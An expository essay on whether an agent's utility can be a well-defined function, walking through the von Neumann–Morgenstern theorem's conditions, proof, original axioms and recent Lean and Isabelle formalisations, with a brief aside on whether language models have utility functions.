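# Can an agent's utility be a well-defined function? The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the attribution of utility

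## What does it mean for an agent to have a utility function?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might end up with, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent is usually a person, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the word for any entity capable of deliberation and action, and writers on artificial intelligence ask whether machines have utility functions too. The best-known reason for expecting an agent to have a utility function is a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose book on game theory appeared in 1944. Roughly, if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, some utility function describes those preferences exactly.

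Nineteenth-century economists largely took "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and they explained preferences by saying that people prefer whatever pleases them more. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, reintroduced numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that they took preferences as basic and constructed the numbers from them. On this approach, Cardiff gets a higher number than Bangkok because the agent prefers Cardiff.

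### Relations and functions

A traveller is choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Her preference relation is the set of all pairs of cities in which she ranks the first at least as high as the second. It has six members: (Cardiff, Bangkok), (Cardiff, Amsterdam), (Bangkok, Amsterdam), and each city paired with itself, since every city ranks at least as high as itself.

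This set determines the rest of her ranking. She strictly prefers one city to another if the set contains the pair in that order but not in the reverse order. She is indifferent between two cities if it contains both orders. If it contains neither, she has not ranked the two cities, which is different from being indifferent between them.

A relation is a set of pairs, and it may link an item to any number of items, including none. For example, Cardiff comes first in three of the traveller's pairs and Amsterdam in only one. A function is a relation that links each item of its domain (the set of things it applies to) to exactly one value. The pairs (Amsterdam, 0), (Bangkok, 0.75) and (Cardiff, 1) make up a function whose domain is the three cities.

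A utility function must give each option exactly one number, but it can give several options the same number. Suppose the traveller comes to like Bangkok exactly as much as Cardiff, and both cities get the number 1. This is still a function, and the shared number correctly describes her indifference. All the options she ranks level with a given option form its indifference class, and every member of a class should get the same number. If Bangkok instead got both 0.5 and 0.75, the assignment would be a relation between cities and numbers but not a function, and there would be no such thing as "the utility of Bangkok".

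The three pairs above define a function whose domain is three cities. It assigns no number to Dublin, which is outside that domain. The claim that someone has a utility function is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the domain, which could be cities, sums of money, or whole courses of a life.

### What the numbers represent

A utility function $u$ represents an agent's preferences when, for any two options $X$ and $Y$ in the domain, $u(X) \geq u(Y)$ holds exactly when the agent ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$. The order of the numbers must therefore capture the agent's whole ranking and nothing more.

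Some preference relations cannot be represented by a utility function. If the traveller strictly preferred Amsterdam to Bangkok, Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam, then Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than itself. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair and the comparisons never conflict in this way.

If one such function exists, many do. If all we know is that the traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, we can assign Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the numbers 1, 2 and 3, or equally −8, 0 and 100. These numbers form an *ordinal* scale, on which only the order is meaningful. The 100 therefore doesn't show that she likes Cardiff especially strongly.

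### Lotteries and differences

A ranking is enough for choosing between cities. It is not enough for choosing between gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries: a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(L) = p_1 u(x_1) + p_2 u(x_2) + \dots + p_n u(x_n)$$

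Suppose the traveller must choose between Bangkok for certain and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Three utility assignments can rank the cities in the same order but differ on whether Bangkok's utility is greater than, less than or equal to the expected utility of the coin toss.

| Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Expected utility of the coin toss | Which option scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
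| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | neither |
| −8 | 0 | 100 | 46 | the coin toss |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 | Bangkok |

If utilities are only ordinal, the rule "choose the option with the highest expected utility" gives no definite advice, because the answer depends on which of several equally good lists of numbers one happened to write down. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, treats this as the serious part of the challenge from Pareto's side.

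Ramsey, like von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring the traveller's utilities by her attitude to lotteries. We assign utilities to two cities by convention, say 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. We then vary the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between those two cities until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If she had been willing to swap Bangkok for a lottery with only a slim chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility would have been barely above Amsterdam's.

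The calculation assumes that she ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces this assumption with conditions on the preferences themselves, such as completeness (she can rank any two lotteries).

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. The new function is the old one multiplied by 4, plus 1. This is a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number $a$ and then adds a constant $b$. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, each expected utility $EU(L)$ becomes $a \cdot EU(L) + b$, so every comparison of lotteries stays the same. Other transformations change some comparisons. Squaring the original numbers keeps the cities in order (0, 0.5625, 1), but the lottery that the traveller ranked level with Bangkok still has an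 expected value of 0.75, which is now higher than Bangkok's 0.5625.

A scale that is fixed except for its zero and its unit, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, is an interval scale, which is one kind of *cardinal* scale. Differences on an interval scale can be compared, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either set of numbers. Ratios of the values are meaningless. Bangkok has three quarters of Cardiff's utility on one scale and four fifths on the other, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit the two are 68 and 50). The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers could rank all lotteries the same way even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

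The utilities of the three cities, together with the expected-utility formula, are enough to rank all of the infinitely many lotteries over those cities.

### Three ways to fail

A function is well-defined if it gives exactly one value to each item of its domain, however the item is described. When a definition contains a step that can be carried out in more than one way, mathematicians have to check that the result is always the same. Measuring utility involves many such steps, such as choosing a lottery that the agent ranks equal to Bangkok, or choosing how to describe an outcome. A supposed utility function can fail to be well-defined in three ways.

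**Some item gets no value.** Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but also prefers Bangkok to every lottery that carries any risk of Amsterdam. On a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility must exceed 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, so it must be at least 1. But it must also be less than 1 because she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and no real number meets both conditions. Schwarz gives the general form of this case as one where von Neumann's method fails to identify a utility function.

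A utility function also cannot represent an agent's preferences if she is unable to compare some of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Any two numbers would rank one loss above the other or rank them equal, and she accepts none of these rankings.

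**Some item gets several values.** Suppose the traveller ranks Bangkok level with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, and also level with a 0.75 chance. The measurement then gives Bangkok two values. Bangkok ranks below a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Cardiff if its value is 0.6, but above that lottery if its value is 0.75. One might instead give Bangkok the whole interval from 0.6 to 0.75. Each city would then have exactly one interval, so we would have a function again, but its values would be intervals, and it would need a new rule for when one interval counts as higher than another.

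This failure is different from the freedom to choose a scale. Bangkok can have a utility of 0.75 on one scale and 4 on another without contradiction, just as a room can be at 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Those are two functions, and each gives Bangkok one value. The failure occurs only if Bangkok gets two values after the zero and the unit are fixed.

**The value changes with the description.** The web page *What does it mean for a function to be well-defined?* gives the example of the rule "add the top and the bottom of the fraction". Under this rule, the number one gets the value 2 when written as 1/1 and 4 when written as 2/2. So the rule defines a function on written fractions but not on numbers. This is a special case of an item with several values, but it deserves its own name because the problem is easy to miss when each application of the rule gives exactly one answer.

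People's choices show the same pattern. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, takes an example from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In one version, people receive 300 dollars and choose between another 100 for sure and a coin toss for another 200 or nothing. In the other, they receive 500 dollars and choose between giving back 100 for sure and a coin toss to give back 200 or nothing. Either way, the sure option leaves them with 400 dollars and the coin toss leaves them with 300 or 500. Most people take the sure option in the first version and the coin toss in the second. If a single utility function on final sums explained both choices, $u(400)$ would have to be both greater and less than $\tfrac12 u(300) + \tfrac12 u(500)$.

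Utility would be a function again if we treated "400 dollars after a gain" and "400 dollars after a loss" as two outcomes. That changes the domain, and it describes the agent fairly only if the agent cares about the difference. Joyce thinks the difference shouldn't matter here, and he calls the switch irrational.

### Existence and possession

Suppose some function represents an agent's preferences. Does the agent *have* a utility function? People who argue about this often conflate two questions.

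One question is whether a representing function exists. The answer depends on the pattern of the preferences, and mathematics can settle it once the pattern is known. LessWrong's *Utility Functions*, a wiki page on a forum for discussing rationality and AI, denies that one exists for individual humans when it warns that utility functions work poorly for them because human drives are not coherent. The answer can also depend on what counts as a preference. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that reading there are no missing comparisons, because an agent who has to pick something will always pick something. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. On that reading the person with the pyramids and the pandas has a real gap in her preferences, whatever she would do if forced to choose. Choices also don't reveal ties,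 since someone who picks Bangkok may prefer it, or may be indifferent and have picked at random.

The other question is whether the function corresponds to anything in the agent beyond the pattern it summarises. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading of the theory, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers typically hold the first view and economists the second. The theorem does not settle which is correct. When Schwarz sets out the argument from the theorem that rational agents rank lotteries by expected utility, he has to add a separate premise that the function the theorem supplies is the agent's true utility function.

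Imagine two travellers with identical preferences over every lottery. One calculates expected utilities from a table of numbers before each decision. The other goes by feel and has never heard of expected utility, but Joyce notes that this doesn't prevent someone from choosing as if she maximised it. The same utility functions represent both travellers' preferences. If "having" a utility function means more than being represented by one, only the first traveller clearly qualifies. Storing numbers doesn't guarantee that they represent an agent's preferences either, since a program could store a number for every outcome and then choose by a rule that ignores them.

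The ambiguity appears in a forum thread, *Does a LLM have a utility function*. One commenter argues that nobody can make an AI safe by changing its utility function unless that function is a distinct component at the engineering level. Another replies that a language model "literally has" a utility function, which ranks returning the most likely next token, given the training data, as the best act. This doesn't answer the first commenter, whose argument was about a component that an engineer could find and edit. One can score a model's outputs by their likelihood whether or not the model contains such a component.

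## Does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assume single-valued utilities?

No, the theorem derives single-valued utilities from conditions on an agent's preferences. It starts from a preference relation over lotteries, which contains no utilities. If the relation meets four conditions, then some function assigns each outcome one number, and the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of those numbers. The four conditions are strong, and an agent who violates any of them has no such function.

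### The four conditions

The usual modern statement of the theorem differs from the one von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. We write $L \succsim M$ if the agent ranks lottery $L$ at least as high as lottery $M$, $L \succ M$ if she strictly prefers $L$, and $L \sim M$ if she ranks them equally. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome with probability 1. The mixture $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N$ is the lottery that results from playing $L$ with probability $\alpha$ and $N$ otherwise. For example, an equal mixture of a sure trip to Bangkok and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff gives a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 1/4 chance of each of the other two cities.

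The conditions must hold for all lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$ over a finite set of outcomes:

- *Completeness*: $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$.
- *Transitivity*: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- *Continuity*: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, then there is a probability $p$ such that $M \sim pL + (1-p)N$.
- *Independence*: for every $\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \leq 1$, $L \succsim M$ if and only if $\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N \succsim \alpha M + (1-\alpha)N$.

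Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. She can choose either a 10% chance of Cardiff or a 10% chance of Bangkok, and both options carry a 90% chance of Amsterdam. Independence requires her to choose the option with Cardiff. The usual argument is that the 90% chance of Amsterdam is the same in both options, so it can't favour either.

The theorem is that, for a finite and non-empty set of outcomes, a preference relation meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function $u$ from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries $L$ and $M$,

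$$L \succsim M \iff EU(L) \geq EU(M).$$

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove the theorem in this form using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They add the conditions in stages, so it is easy to see what each one contributes.

### At most one number

With finitely many outcomes, completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome $B$ and a worst outcome $W$. If the agent ranks $B$ and $W$ level, she ranks all outcomes level, and any constant function represents her preferences. Otherwise $B \succ W$, and we can measure the other outcomes against these two. Let the $p$ ticket be the lottery that gives $B$ with probability $p$ and $W$ otherwise. For the traveller, the 0.6 ticket is a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam. As in the earlier measurement of Bangkok, we would like to define $u(x)$ as *the* $p$ for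 which $x$ is level with the $p$ ticket.

The word "the" in this definition needs a justification. Parsert and Kaliszyk write the definition with an Isabelle operator that returns one value with the stated property, even if several have it, and still returns something if none does. The definition therefore always produces a number, even where the procedure makes no sense, so they have to prove separately that exactly one $p$ fits. To handle ties for best and worst, they also prove that the agent is indifferent among all the best lotteries and among all the worst.

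Suppose the traveller ranks Bangkok level with the 0.6 ticket and also level with the 0.7 ticket. By transitivity, she must rank the two tickets level, but independence makes this impossible.

She prefers the 0.7 ticket to a sure trip to Amsterdam. The ticket is 0.7 Cardiff plus 0.3 Amsterdam, and a sure trip to Amsterdam is 0.7 Amsterdam plus 0.3 Amsterdam. The two differ only in the 0.7 part, where she prefers Cardiff. (Independence holds in both directions, so it carries over strict preferences as well as weak ones.)

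Next, we can turn the 0.7 ticket into the 0.6 ticket by adding a one-in-seven chance that someone swaps it for Amsterdam, since $\tfrac67 \times 0.7 = 0.6$. Write $T_p$ for the $p$ ticket:

$$T_{0.7} = \tfrac17 T_{0.7} + \tfrac67 T_{0.7}, \qquad T_{0.6} = \tfrac17\,\text{Amsterdam} + \tfrac67 T_{0.7}.$$

These differ only in the one-seventh part, and we have just seen that she prefers the 0.7 ticket to Amsterdam. So she strictly prefers the 0.7 ticket to the 0.6 ticket, which contradicts her ranking them equally. The same argument works for any two different probabilities.

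The derivation uses transitivity and independence but not continuity, and Parsert and Kaliszyk prove this part before they bring continuity in.

The other conditions do not imply the result on their own either. A traveller who wants a guarantee might rank a certain trip to Cardiff above everything else, and rank all other lotteries level. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and they meet the continuity condition. They even meet one direction of independence, because whenever $L \succsim M$, her mixtures of $L$ and $M$ with a third lottery are in the same order or level. The other direction fails, because she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam but ranks a coin toss between them no higher than a sure trip to Amsterdam. If we try to measure her utility for Bangkok, she ranks it level with the 0.6 ticket, the 0.7 ticket and every other ticket short of certainty, so the measurement gives every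 number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

### At least one number

Every outcome $x$ ranks between $B$ and $W$, so continuity directly supplies a $p$ for which the agent is indifferent between $x$ and a lottery that gives $B$ with probability $p$ and $W$ otherwise. A critic could fairly say that assuming continuity comes close to assuming half of the result.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a version of continuity that doesn't mention exact ties, so the existence of $p$ has to be proved. This version requires that if $L \succ M \succ N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ falls strictly between $L$ and $M$, and another falls strictly between $M$ and $N$. Let $x$ be an outcome strictly between $B$ and $W$, and consider all the probabilities whose tickets the agent ranks above $x$. Let $p^*$ be their greatest lower bound, the largest number that is less than or equal to all of them.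 The next step is to determine how she ranks the $p^*$ ticket against $x$.

If she ranked the $p^*$ ticket above $x$, then by continuity she would also rank a ticket with a slightly higher chance of $W$ above $x$. The collection would then contain a probability smaller than $p^*$, which is impossible. If she ranked the $p^*$ ticket below $x$, she would also rank a ticket with a slightly higher chance of $B$ below $x$. Every ticket with a lower chance of $B$ than that one would rank below $x$ too, so the collection would start higher than $p^*$, which is also impossible. By completeness, she must therefore rank the $p^*$ ticket level with $x$.

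Completeness matters in the last sentence. Without it, the $p^*$ ticket might rank neither above $x$, nor below it, nor level with it.

Continuity excludes the earlier traveller who refused any risk of Amsterdam and so left Bangkok without a number.

### Why lotteries get their expected utility

So far each outcome has exactly one number, and the numbers rank the outcomes in the agent's order of preference. The proof still has to show that the agent ranks lotteries by averaging these numbers, and this step also uses independence.

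Suppose $u(\text{Bangkok}) = 0.6$, and consider a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Bangkok is level with the 0.6 ticket, so by independence we can replace Bangkok with that ticket without changing how the traveller ranks the coin toss:

$$\tfrac12\,\text{Bangkok} + \tfrac12\,\text{Amsterdam} \;\sim\; \tfrac12 T_{0.6} + \tfrac12\,\text{Amsterdam} = T_{0.3}.$$

The new lottery gives Cardiff with probability $\tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ and Amsterdam otherwise. So the coin toss must be worth 0.3, which is also its expected utility, $\tfrac12 \times 0.6 + \tfrac12 \times 0$.

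The same method handles any lottery. Suppose a lottery gives a 0.5 chance of Bangkok, a 0.2 chance of Cardiff and a 0.3 chance of Amsterdam. Replacing Bangkok with the 0.6 ticket makes the total chance of Cardiff $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5$, so she is indifferent between this lottery and a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. In general, replacing the outcomes of a lottery $L$ with their tickets one at a time turns $L$ into the ticket whose probability is $EU(L)$. Since she always prefers the ticket with the better chance of $B$, she ranks lotteries by their expected utilities.

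The replacement treats "a coin toss for the 0.6 ticket" and "a 0.3 chance of Cardiff" as the same thing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth condition, called reduction of compound lotteries, under which the agent is indifferent between two lotteries if they lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities, however many stages they have. Parsert and Kaliszyk don't need to list it, because they define a lottery by the probabilities of its outcomes, so a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent are the same object. Either way, the theorem doesn't cover somebody who enjoys the suspense of a second draw. Here the theorem does presuppose something about well-definedness, namely that the agent's ranking of a gamble doesn't change with its description as long as the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same.

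We have now used independence for two purposes, and securing single values requires much weaker assumptions than the other. Each outcome has at most one number if the agent's preferences are transitive and she always prefers a better chance of $B$. She could meet both requirements, rank Bangkok level with the 0.6 ticket and no other, and still rank a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam level with the 0.25 ticket. Bangkok's number would be well-defined, but we couldn't use it to work out her ranking of lotteries by averaging.

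### The converse

Any agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets the four conditions. Completeness and transitivity hold because real numbers are always comparable and their order is transitive. For independence, note that

$$EU(\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N) = \alpha\,EU(L) + (1-\alpha)\,EU(N).$$

When we compare this with the same expression for $M$, the terms in $N$ cancel, and dividing by $\alpha$ leaves the comparison between $L$ and $M$. For continuity, suppose the three expected utilities are 10, 7 and 5. We need a $p$ with $10p + 5(1-p) = 7$, and $p = 0.4$ works. Such a $p$ exists whenever the second number lies between the other two.

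So an agent who violates one of the conditions doesn't rank lotteries by the expected value of any utility function. She may still have a utility function of a weaker kind. The traveller who wants a guarantee violates independence, but we can represent her ranking by assigning 1 to the certain trip to Cardiff and 0 to every other lottery. This function on lotteries is single-valued, but it isn't the expectation of any function on cities, since the 0.7 ticket would then have to score higher than a sure trip to Amsterdam.

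### Does the theorem assume that everything reduces to one utility?

People often complain that the theorem assumes single-valued utilities. They argue that a person cares about safety, money, friendship and sunshine, and that a theory that begins with a single scale assumes she can trade these off against each other.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a single utility scale from four conditions on an agent's preferences, rather than assuming one at the start. The only numbers in those conditions are probabilities, and the outcomes can be as complex as we like. For example, one outcome can be "a safe week in the rain" and another "a dangerous week in the sun". An agent can care about ten different things, provided that she can rank any two lotteries and that her rankings meet the other three conditions.

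But the agent's rankings must already trade her concerns off against each other. Suppose a traveller always puts safety first and lets sunshine decide only between equally safe trips. She prefers a safe week in the sun to a safe week in the rain, and a safe week in the rain to a dangerous week in the sun. She would accept no extra risk of danger to exchange rain for sun, which violates continuity. Another traveller may be unable to say whether a large gain in sunshine makes up for a small loss of safety, which violates completeness. Neither traveller reduces her concerns to one scale, and the theorem doesn't apply to either.

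The complaint is therefore much stronger as an objection to the theorem's conditions than to its proof. Anyone who thinks that an agent's values don't reduce to one utility has to reject at least one condition for that agent, and can then defend that rejection. Continuity, for example, is harder to reject than it looks, because people who say that nothing is worth risking their lives for still cross busy roads to buy ice cream. Completeness is easier to doubt, because an agent with no view on a strange comparison isn't obviously confused.

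Someone might also insist that Bangkok is level with both the 0.6 and the 0.7 ticket. That is possible, but the contradiction in the proof shows that the traveller can't then meet all the theorem's conditions. Perhaps she prefers the 0.7 ticket when she sees the two side by side but can't tell either apart from Bangkok in value, so her indifference isn't transitive. Perhaps she hasn't ranked Bangkok against the tickets in that range, and "level" is the wrong word for a missing comparison. Or she may not care whether her chance of Cardiff is 0.6 or 0.7, like the traveller who wants a guarantee, and so she breaks independence.

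The procedure may also seem circular, because we choose the utilities so that the agent comes out as maximising expected utility and then conclude that she maximises it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that we are applying the rule backwards, to infer utilities from choices, as is normal in measurement. When we can't observe a quantity directly, we have to assume how it relates to something we can observe. That assumption can be false of a given agent. Since the traveller ranks Bangkok level with the 0.6 ticket, for example, we can predict that she ranks a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam level with the 0.3 ticket. If she ranks it level with the 0.2 ticket instead, no utility function on the three cities fits her. The textbook adds that we can't use the method to draw conclusions about choices where the agent doesn't know the objective probabilities.

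### A family of functions

Any positive affine transformation of the traveller's utilities ranks the lotteries in the same way by expected utility. The uniqueness part of the theorem is the stronger claim that only these transformations do.

To see why, let $v$ be another function that represents the traveller's preferences by expected utility. She ranks Bangkok level with the 0.6 ticket, so

$$v(\text{Bangkok}) = 0.6\,v(\text{Cardiff}) + 0.4\,v(\text{Amsterdam}).$$

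Once we have chosen $v$'s values for Cardiff and Amsterdam, we have no freedom left. For any outcome $x$, the corresponding equation is

$$v(x) = v(W) + u(x)\,[v(B) - v(W)].$$

This is $u(x)$ times a positive number, plus a constant, as the theorem claims.

An arithmetic slip in Li (2025), *From Axioms to Algorithms*, illustrates how tightly preferences constrain utilities. Li gives Paris, Rome and a remote village the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, then multiplies by 4 and adds 1, and prints the results as 5, 3.5 and 1. Rome should get 3.8. With 3.5, Rome would be level with a 62.5% chance of Paris and otherwise the village, instead of a 70% chance, so the printed numbers represent different preferences.

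All these scales have the same ratios of differences, and these ratios correspond to the odds in gambles. With Bangkok at 0.6, the steps from Amsterdam to Bangkok and from Bangkok to Cardiff are in the ratio 3 to 2. The traveller is indifferent between taking Bangkok and a gamble with odds of 3 to 2 for Cardiff against Amsterdam.

The choice of measuring points doesn't matter either. Suppose Dublin joins the list, the traveller prefers it to Cardiff, and she ranks Cardiff level with an even chance of Dublin or Amsterdam. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how to extend the old scale to such a case. Cardiff's utility of 1 must be half of Dublin's, so Dublin gets 2. We could instead start with Dublin at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. Cardiff then gets 0.5. Bangkok is level with a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, and therefore with a 0.3 chance of Dublin, so it gets 0.3. The first method gives Amsterdam,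 Bangkok, Cardiff and Dublin utilities of 0, 0.6, 1 and 2. The second gives each city half that value, so the scales differ only in their unit. An agent who broke the conditions might give inconsistent answers.

This uniqueness covers only functions that rank lotteries by their expectation. Scoring each lottery by the cube of its expected utility gives exactly the same ranking, because cubing preserves order. The 0.5 ticket then scores 0.125, which isn't the average of the scores of Cardiff and Amsterdam. The agent's preferences don't establish that the uncubed numbers, rather than the cubed ones, are the real strengths of her desires for the lotteries.

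### What the machine-checked proofs establish

Li's 2025 paper is an attempt to formalise the theorem in Lean 4, which, like Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs. Parsert and Kaliszyk placed the Isabelle proof, *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, in a public archive in 2018.

Li defines a lottery as a function that gives every outcome a non-negative probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The paper states the four conditions, splitting independence into one clause for strict preferences and one for ties, and proves that the two clauses together are equivalent to the usual "if and only if". From these conditions, Li derives in Lean that the agent prefers a ticket with a better chance of the best outcome, that the agent is indifferent between each outcome and exactly one ticket, and that utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation. In the abstract, Li reports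 a machine-verified proof that a utility function exists, but the Lean code for this part in the appendix ends before the crucial last step, which replaces outcomes with tickets to obtain expected utility. Li gives that step in prose, under a heading that describes it as an outline beyond the Lean code.

The continuity condition has a more serious problem. As printed, it requires that whenever lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ satisfy $p \succsim q \succsim r$ and $p \succ r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ ranks strictly above $q$. This allows $q$ to be $p$ itself. If both are Cardiff and $r$ is Amsterdam, the traveller must prefer some lottery with a real risk of Amsterdam to a certain trip to Cardiff. But Li also proves from independence that she ranks every such lottery below Cardiff. So only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the conditions as printed. The same problem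 appears in the existence proof, which places the matching probability strictly below 1 for every outcome, including the best one, whose utility should be exactly 1. A simple repair is to apply the condition only when $p \succ q \succ r$, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does, and to treat the best and worst outcomes separately.

The paper's code for computing utilities from preferences doesn't test the conditions either. Its sample agent answers "yes" to every comparison, so it is indifferent between all options, and the function that should build the utilities returns 0 for every outcome. Li labels both as placeholders. A comment in the code lists outputs such as 0.85 for Apple shares, which this function cannot produce.

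Lean's check can be correct even if hardly any agent satisfies the theorem's premises, because a proof checker confirms only that the conclusions follow from the premises. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) formalise a different representation theorem and point out that a clean report from the checker doesn't mean a theorem has no assumptions. A simple additive model showed that a condition in their own draft was too strong, so they replaced it with a weaker one.

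The same kind of test would have revealed the mistake in Li's 2025 paper. Li proves that expected-utility maximisers satisfy independence but doesn't prove that they satisfy the paper's continuity condition, and an attempt would have failed for any agent with a strict preference. Parsert and Kaliszyk prove that expected-utility maximisers satisfy all of their conditions, so any utility function that gives two outcomes different numbers yields an agent with strict preferences who meets every condition.

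## What did von Neumann and Morgenstern's own version leave unstated?

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* does not list independence among its axioms, though modern statements of the theorem do. The theorem is still correct because von Neumann and Morgenstern built the condition into the objects that the axioms describe. These objects are "utilities", which at this stage are neither lotteries nor numbers, and mixing two of them makes sense only if a form of independence already holds.

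### Utilities before numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared merely ordinal utility with the early study of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not say how much warmer. Physicists later found a numerical scale for temperature, and von Neumann and Morgenstern thought gambles could provide one for utility.

Their method is the one used to find Bangkok's utility. For example, if a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, his choice between a coffee and a 50–50 chance of tea or milk shows which of the two preferences is stronger.

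A critic could object that this assumes preferences have sizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that they had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities. They added that "the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them", whatever those utilities may be.

The book gives these abstract utilities an ordering, $u > v$, and a mixing operation, $\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v$, where $\alpha$ is a probability strictly between 0 and 1. (In this passage $u$ and $v$ are the abstract utilities themselves, not functions.) The model is physics. Joining two objects is something we do to objects, and we call it "adding their masses" because ordinary addition of numbers turns out to describe it. Mixing utilities is meant to be more like finding the centre of gravity of two positions. Numbers come last, through a function $\nu$ that preserves the ordering and satisfies

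$$\nu(\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v) = \alpha\,\nu(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\nu(v).$$

The axioms that guarantee such a function are, in slightly condensed form:

- For any two utilities, exactly one of $u = v$, $u > v$ and $v > u$ holds.
- If $u > v$ and $v > w$, then $u > w$.
- If $v > u$, every mixture of the two is above $u$. If $v < u$, every mixture is below $u$.
- If $w$ lies between $u$ and $v$, some mixture of $u$ and $v$ is below $w$ and some mixture is above it.
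- The order in which we name the two ingredients of a mixture doesn't matter.
- Mixing in two steps is the same as mixing in one: $\alpha(\beta u + (1-\beta)v) + (1-\alpha)v = \alpha\beta\,u + (1-\alpha\beta)v$.

None of these compares two mixtures that share a third ingredient, which is the comparison that independence is about.

### The condition behind the equals sign

In the modern version, two lotteries remain distinct even when an agent ranks them equally. The book's first axiom writes a tie as an equation, $u = v$, so the tied lotteries have one and the same utility. Similarly, according to a footnote, points on the same indifference curve, which economists draw through equally good options, "must be identified", meaning treated as the same. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, therefore read the book's utilities as indifference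 classes, where the utility of a lottery $L$ is the class $[L]$ of all lotteries that the agent ranks equally with $L$.

To mix two classes, we pick a lottery from each, mix those lotteries, and take the class of the result:

$$\alpha[L] + (1-\alpha)[N] = [\alpha L + (1-\alpha)N].$$

We can usually pick in many ways, so the operation is well-defined only if every pick leads to the same class. For all lotteries $L$, $L'$ and $N$, and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, we need

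$$L \sim L' \;\Longrightarrow\; \alpha L + (1-\alpha)N \;\sim\; \alpha L' + (1-\alpha)N.$$

This is the substitution rule, a form of independence. It covers only indifference, but Fishburn and Wakker note that it is equivalent to the versions about preference if suitable ordering and continuity conditions hold. Written in terms of lotteries, the rule is a substantial claim about the agent, which she may not satisfy. It looks like pure logic when written in terms of classes, because if $[L] = [L']$ we may replace one with the other in any formula.

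Adding masses depends on a similar condition. If we join objects $A$ and $B$, the total mass must stay the same when we replace $A$ with another object of equal mass. We know from experience that it does, but we couldn't have deduced this from the meaning of "mass". Fishburn and Wakker point out that we have no comparable experience to support the corresponding claim about gambles.

Some physical quantities fail the test. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, repeats a report that blending two different petrols, each with octane number 100, can give a petrol with octane number 105. Blending the first petrol with more of itself would give 100. So blending is a well-defined operation on petrols but not on octane numbers, because the octane numbers of the ingredients and their proportions don't determine the octane number of the blend.

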